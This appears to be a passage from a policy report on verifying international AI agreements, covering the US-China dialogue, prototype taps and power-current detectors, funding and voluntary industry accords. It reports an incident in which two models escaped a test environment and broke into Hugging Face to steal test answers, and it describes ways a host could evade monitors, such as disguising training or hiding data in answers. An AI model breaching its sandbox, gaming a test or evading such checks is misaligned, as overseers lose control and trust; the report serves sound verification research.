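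Third, interest is spreading beyond the nonprofits. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) concluded that companies' own reports could not replace outside checks. In July 2026 leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a post by Amodo, which has a commercial interest in such tools. These are only requests and recommendations, but NTI had little more than recommendations when the State Department took up its partnership in 2014.

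On balance, the objection does not show that the work is premature, because several of the methods would take years to develop. It does suggest that nonprofits should give complete treaty designs lower priority than equipment and procedures that would be useful under many agreements, such as secure chip location and a trusted data centre.

### The US-China dialogue of 2026

After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up an official dialogue on AI. In September they established the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese government calls it AI.

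Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agenda on 10 November, a week before another summit in Shenzhen. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The plan contained no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). At the September meeting, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead.

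There is no public sign that the dialogue has taken up verification or any of the agendas. Even for the incident channel, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted shortly before the summit that neither government had said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a nonprofit, designed a fuller version in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, with technical subgroups and a joint review after each incident, but there is no evidence that the governments used it. The Safe AI Forum's paper came out five days after the Shenzhen summit ended, too late to influence it.

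The talks also show the problem that Daley described. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials defended the talks by arguing that they would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, an argument Chinese officials can also read. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warned that disputes over intent, access and verification could easily disrupt the dialogue.

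The nonprofits' work is most likely to enter the talks through safety testing. If each government starts to rely on the other's safety tests, it will want proof that a company released the same model it tested. Scher and Thiergart listed that problem in 2024, and solving it would not require either country to accept a limit on training.

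## Prototypes of AI verification equipment and who pays for them

Most of the equipment in the nonprofits' AI verification agendas did not exist when the agendas came out, but by mid-2026 engineers were building some of it. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, was working on a prototype for a rack of AI chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, was running a testbed in which a government-funded team tries to defeat verification equipment. In July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools of this kind. The government has since obtained voluntary promises about safety audits from six companies, which only partly matches the employees' request.

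A year earlier, the work was still mostly on paper. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a design study, compared the signals a monitoring device could use, including a chip's memory, instructions, network traffic and power use. Signals that look similar across makes of chip are preferable because engineers have less to redesign for each make. Network traffic and power use are fairly similar across makes, and the prototypes rely heavily on them.

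### Checking work by repeating it

Recomputation means recording what goes into and out of a group of chips, repeating some of the work on other machines, and comparing the results. Baker and colleagues sketched a version in their RAND agenda, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a possible recording device. A simple system would work roughly like this:

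1. The two sides put a tap on the cables that connect a rack of AI chips to the outside. Both examine it first, because the host fears that it will leak data and the inspector fears that it will miss some.
2. The host declares what the rack is doing, for example answering users' questions with a particular model.
3. The tap computes a hash of each piece of traffic, a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint.
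4. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the host has to produce the data behind them. Changing a single character of the data would change the hash, so the host cannot substitute a more innocent record.
5. A separate cluster that the inspector trusts runs the declared model on the recorded inputs and compares its outputs with the recorded ones.
6. The inspector learns whether they match, without seeing the data. A mismatch suggests that the rack did something other than the declared work.

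The result is much like the green or red lamp on a nuclear information barrier, and it has the same weakness, since both sides have to trust the machine that produces it.

Random sampling keeps the cost down. Suppose that 1% of the jobs on a rack are undeclared, and the inspector recomputes *n* jobs chosen at random. If a mismatch always shows, the chance of catching at least one undeclared job is

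1 − 0.99ⁿ

This is about 63% for 100 jobs and 95% for 300. A sample of 300 works about as well in a data centre that runs a million jobs as in one that runs ten thousand. If only one job in a thousand is undeclared, the inspector needs about 3,000 samples to reach 95%. A host could also put a large banned computation into one job among millions, so it would be better to sample hours of chip time than jobs.

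The comparison can also fail when nobody has cheated. Two chips running the same model on the same question can get slightly different numbers, because they may add long lists of numbers in different orders and round as they go. Most models also choose their words partly at random. If one honest job in 1,000 failed the comparison, an inspector who sampled 300 jobs would have a 26% chance of at least one false alarm.

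*DiFR* (2025) offers two ways to compare outputs despite these differences. Token-DiFR compares the tokens, which are the words and word fragments that a model produces. The host and the checker must use the same starting number for their random choices. Token-DiFR reliably detected wrongly configured models in batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, or very roughly 4,000 to 7,500 English words. The result applies to the batch as a whole, so one altered answer might go unnoticed. Activation-DiFR compares numbers from inside the model and can detect a small rounding error from a single token, but it needs more data from the host.

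A tap on the outside cables could also miss the training of a secret model, because a rack can train one without sending anything out. It would mainly stop the host from getting the results out of the building, and even that is difficult because someone could hide data in the timing or wording of ordinary answers. Additional taps on the cables between the chips would record more of the computation. Baker and colleagues also considered tapping the connection between each chip and its memory, but the closer a tap is to the chip, the more of the company's secrets pass through it.

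### Measuring the electric current

Another check is to measure the current in a chip's power cable. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) measured the current that a GPU, the usual kind of AI chip, draws while idle, running a finished model (inference) or training one. He used a Rogowski coil, a loop of wire that fits around a cable and senses changes in the current. From 23.4 hours of recordings, he built a detector based only on permitted work, in this case idling and inference, that flagged anything else. An inspector could therefore use it without any examples of cheating.

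Kimpson tested five ways of disguising training. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of time windows containing training, disguised or not. When the chip alternated between declared inference and hidden training, the detector caught all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

One false alarm sounds harmless, but a data centre has thousands of chips. With 5,000 chips and the same rate for each, inspectors would face

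5,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 570 false alarms an hour

One alarm is not enough to establish the rate, but inspectors could wait to respond until many chips triggered alarms at once, as they probably would during a large training run. Someone would still have to show that this works on a whole cluster.

The detector's accuracy also depends on the recordings it is built from. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the detector treated idling as suspicious 99.97% of the time, a mistake that any inspector would notice. But if the operator secretly trained a model during the recording, the detector could later miss hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work. The scientists at Menzingen similarly worried that a host might tamper with the background measurement. Inspectors could guard against such tampering by supervising the recording, but they would then need some of the access that the equipment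 was supposed to make unnecessary.

### The pilots at Amodo and Lucid

In its summer 2026 post *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo says it is combining network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It is also working on traffic hashing, power analysis and ways to wipe a chip's memory. Because DiFR checks inference, the pilot will probably be most useful for confirming that a company is running the model it declared. Proving that a training run used the agreed code and data, which the post also mentions, would require a different comparison.

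Lucid has put measuring equipment on racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. The red team, the specialists who try to defeat the equipment, has government funding and technical authority over the test plan. According to the post, the team publishes its results, including negative ones.

This arrangement addresses a weakness of the nuclear exercises in Norway, at Jülich and at Menzingen, which did not establish how often inspectors would catch a determined cheat. It also goes beyond Kimpson's experiment, in which he chose the five disguises himself. An engineer who has worked on a device for a year is seldom the best person to find ways to defeat it, and an opponent might think of a sixth disguise.

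But these descriptions come from the companies. The post contains no measurements from either pilot and does not name the government that funds the red team. A Chinese official would presumably want to know whether it was the American government. Lucid's policy on negative results will matter most if the red team publishes a failure that leads the company to lose a customer.

### Private and public money

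These projects don't disclose enough to total the spending on AI verification. Amodo's post omits the H200 pilot's cost and funders, as well as the amount the government pays for Lucid's red team. The clearest figure for private funding is the roughly $1.6 million that donors have given the Safe AI Forum, but that money pays for dialogues and the organization itself, not equipment.

Figures for public spending are no easier to interpret. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funder, supports the Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists formal verification, the mathematical proof that software does what its designers specified, among the research teams' specialities. This could help engineers write trustworthy software for a network tap, but it does not by itself show whether another country is keeping an agreement. Counting the whole programme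 as AI verification would exaggerate what the British government spends on it.

Private donors and governments seem to be funding different work. In the known projects, donors have paid for much of the writing and meetings, and at least one government has begun to pay for testing. The Princeton warhead project also began with private money. The available figures are too incomplete to show whether more of the money now comes from private or public sources.

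A private donor could afford a small pilot. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, the eight H100 chips in a typical server would cost around $250,000, about half of VERTIC's recent grant to study China's nuclear programme. Salaries would probably cost more than the chips. A conditional offer like Buffett's could also attract government money, but it would not secure permission to install the equipment in the most important data centres.

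### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They worried that AI was doing more of the work of developing its successors. They warned that this could speed up progress so much that people would no longer understand the new systems or be able to control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing this work. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day. Of these, 267, almost a quarter, were anonymous, according to akrolsmir's copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The total was 1,273 two days later, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026), and later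 passed 1,300.

The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, linked the statement to a recent incident in which two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of slowing down later. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately.

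Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the statement, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed pacing with the White House, as reported in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The statement was therefore not a revolt by staff against their employers, and it is hard to tell how much the nonprofits added.

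The argument for the statement resembled Hibbs's argument for nuclear verification research. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi argued that companies and governments might one day need to slow AI development together, and that without groundwork they would either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods. This is persuasive up to a point, but the signatories did not specify which tools they wanted, and a tap that checks inference would do little to enforce a limit on research.

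### What the government has done since

In August the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), it had still not published the framework in September. On 8 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Vice President Vance has raised a similar worry, which verification is meant to address.

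Others pressed the companies to act by themselves. Early in September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws published a statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) calling on the leading developers to agree on a common pacing framework. Within two weeks, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had all said that AI development needed to slow down. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) noted that the proposals depended on cooperation between the companies and, to some extent, on regulation, and listed competition, profit and President Trump's opposition among the obstacles.

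On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported the signing the next day. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

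The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published a timetable. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, set out what SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised:

| What each company promised | By the end of |
|---|---|
| A team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| An auditor from outside the company | December 2026 |
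| A published schedule for technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Minimum in-house standards for those controls | January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (an aim only) | January 2027 |

The five promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. None of the promises commits anyone to an international effort or to paying for verification equipment. The companies have not yet announced their technical controls, which could include some of this equipment.

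The audits may still help, because an auditor working inside a company's data centres would learn what managed access involves and might let engineers test a tap there. The audits also matter to diplomacy. Ahead of the September talks between the two governments, Chinese state television said that the United States should subject its own companies to third-party audits before asking China to restrict its models. The accord partly meets this demand, although auditors hired by the companies may not impress Beijing. Illinois has gone further with a law requiring independent audits of advanced models from January 2028.

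### Dependence on AI companies

Researchers need a company's permission to attach a tap to its training cluster, whereas a seismologist can record a nuclear test from another country. AI companies can therefore influence who tests verification equipment and what they test it for. Amodo has asked companies and governments which claims it should prioritize, which is sensible because a tool that no one will install is of little use. But a company has more reason to suggest a claim that it can easily prove, such as which model it is running, than one that would expose all its chips to inspection.

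AI safety testing already has this problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) warned that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on outside assessors they choose.

Staff also move between the two sides. The *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of GovAI, an AI governance research and training organization, lists Google DeepMind among the places where alumni of its programmes went to work. AI companies also asked GovAI's researchers for advice on their safety policies. In the same year, its researchers worked out how independent reviewers could check whether companies keep their safety commitments. A critic could fairly ask whether someone who hopes to work at DeepMind would design a review that DeepMind would strongly dislike. But other alumni went to the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute,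 and these ties do not show that anyone altered a finding.

Donors can have conflicts of interest too. A donor who owns shares in an AI company might prefer to fund research on rules that would mostly burden its rivals. Readers can check for such ties only when projects name their donors.

The companies' motives are also mixed. Limits on everyone could protect the firms already ahead, and when Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown, both of their companies planned to sell shares to the public. Tyler Johnston, founder of a watchdog group called the Midas Project, told Nolan that agreement among such bitter rivals was a warning to take seriously. That seems right, but a company gives up little by asking for tools that do not exist yet. Letting a hostile red team work on one of its training clusters would be much better evidence that it meant what it said.

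The best defence of these ties is that the companies employ many of the people who know how large clusters work. Nuclear verification also depended on insiders, and NTI's study of warhead declarations relied partly on staff from American weapons laboratories. Researchers can also check measurements without trusting the person who made them. For example, anyone with a GPU and a suitable coil can try Kimpson's experiment. The conflicts of interest are more worrying when people choose which claims to verify, because no experiment can show that they chose the right ones.

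Public funding would reduce dependence on companies, but it can create dependence on the government. Officials at the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, which is supposed to be independent, were recently told to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A government red team could come under similar pressure if its results embarrassed a president or a favoured company.

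The Federation of American Scientists proposed an independent clearinghouse to accredit and fund the people who evaluate AI systems, so that their income would not come from the companies they examine. The clearinghouse would still need a way to get its evaluators access to those companies, and under the September accord each company hires its own auditor.
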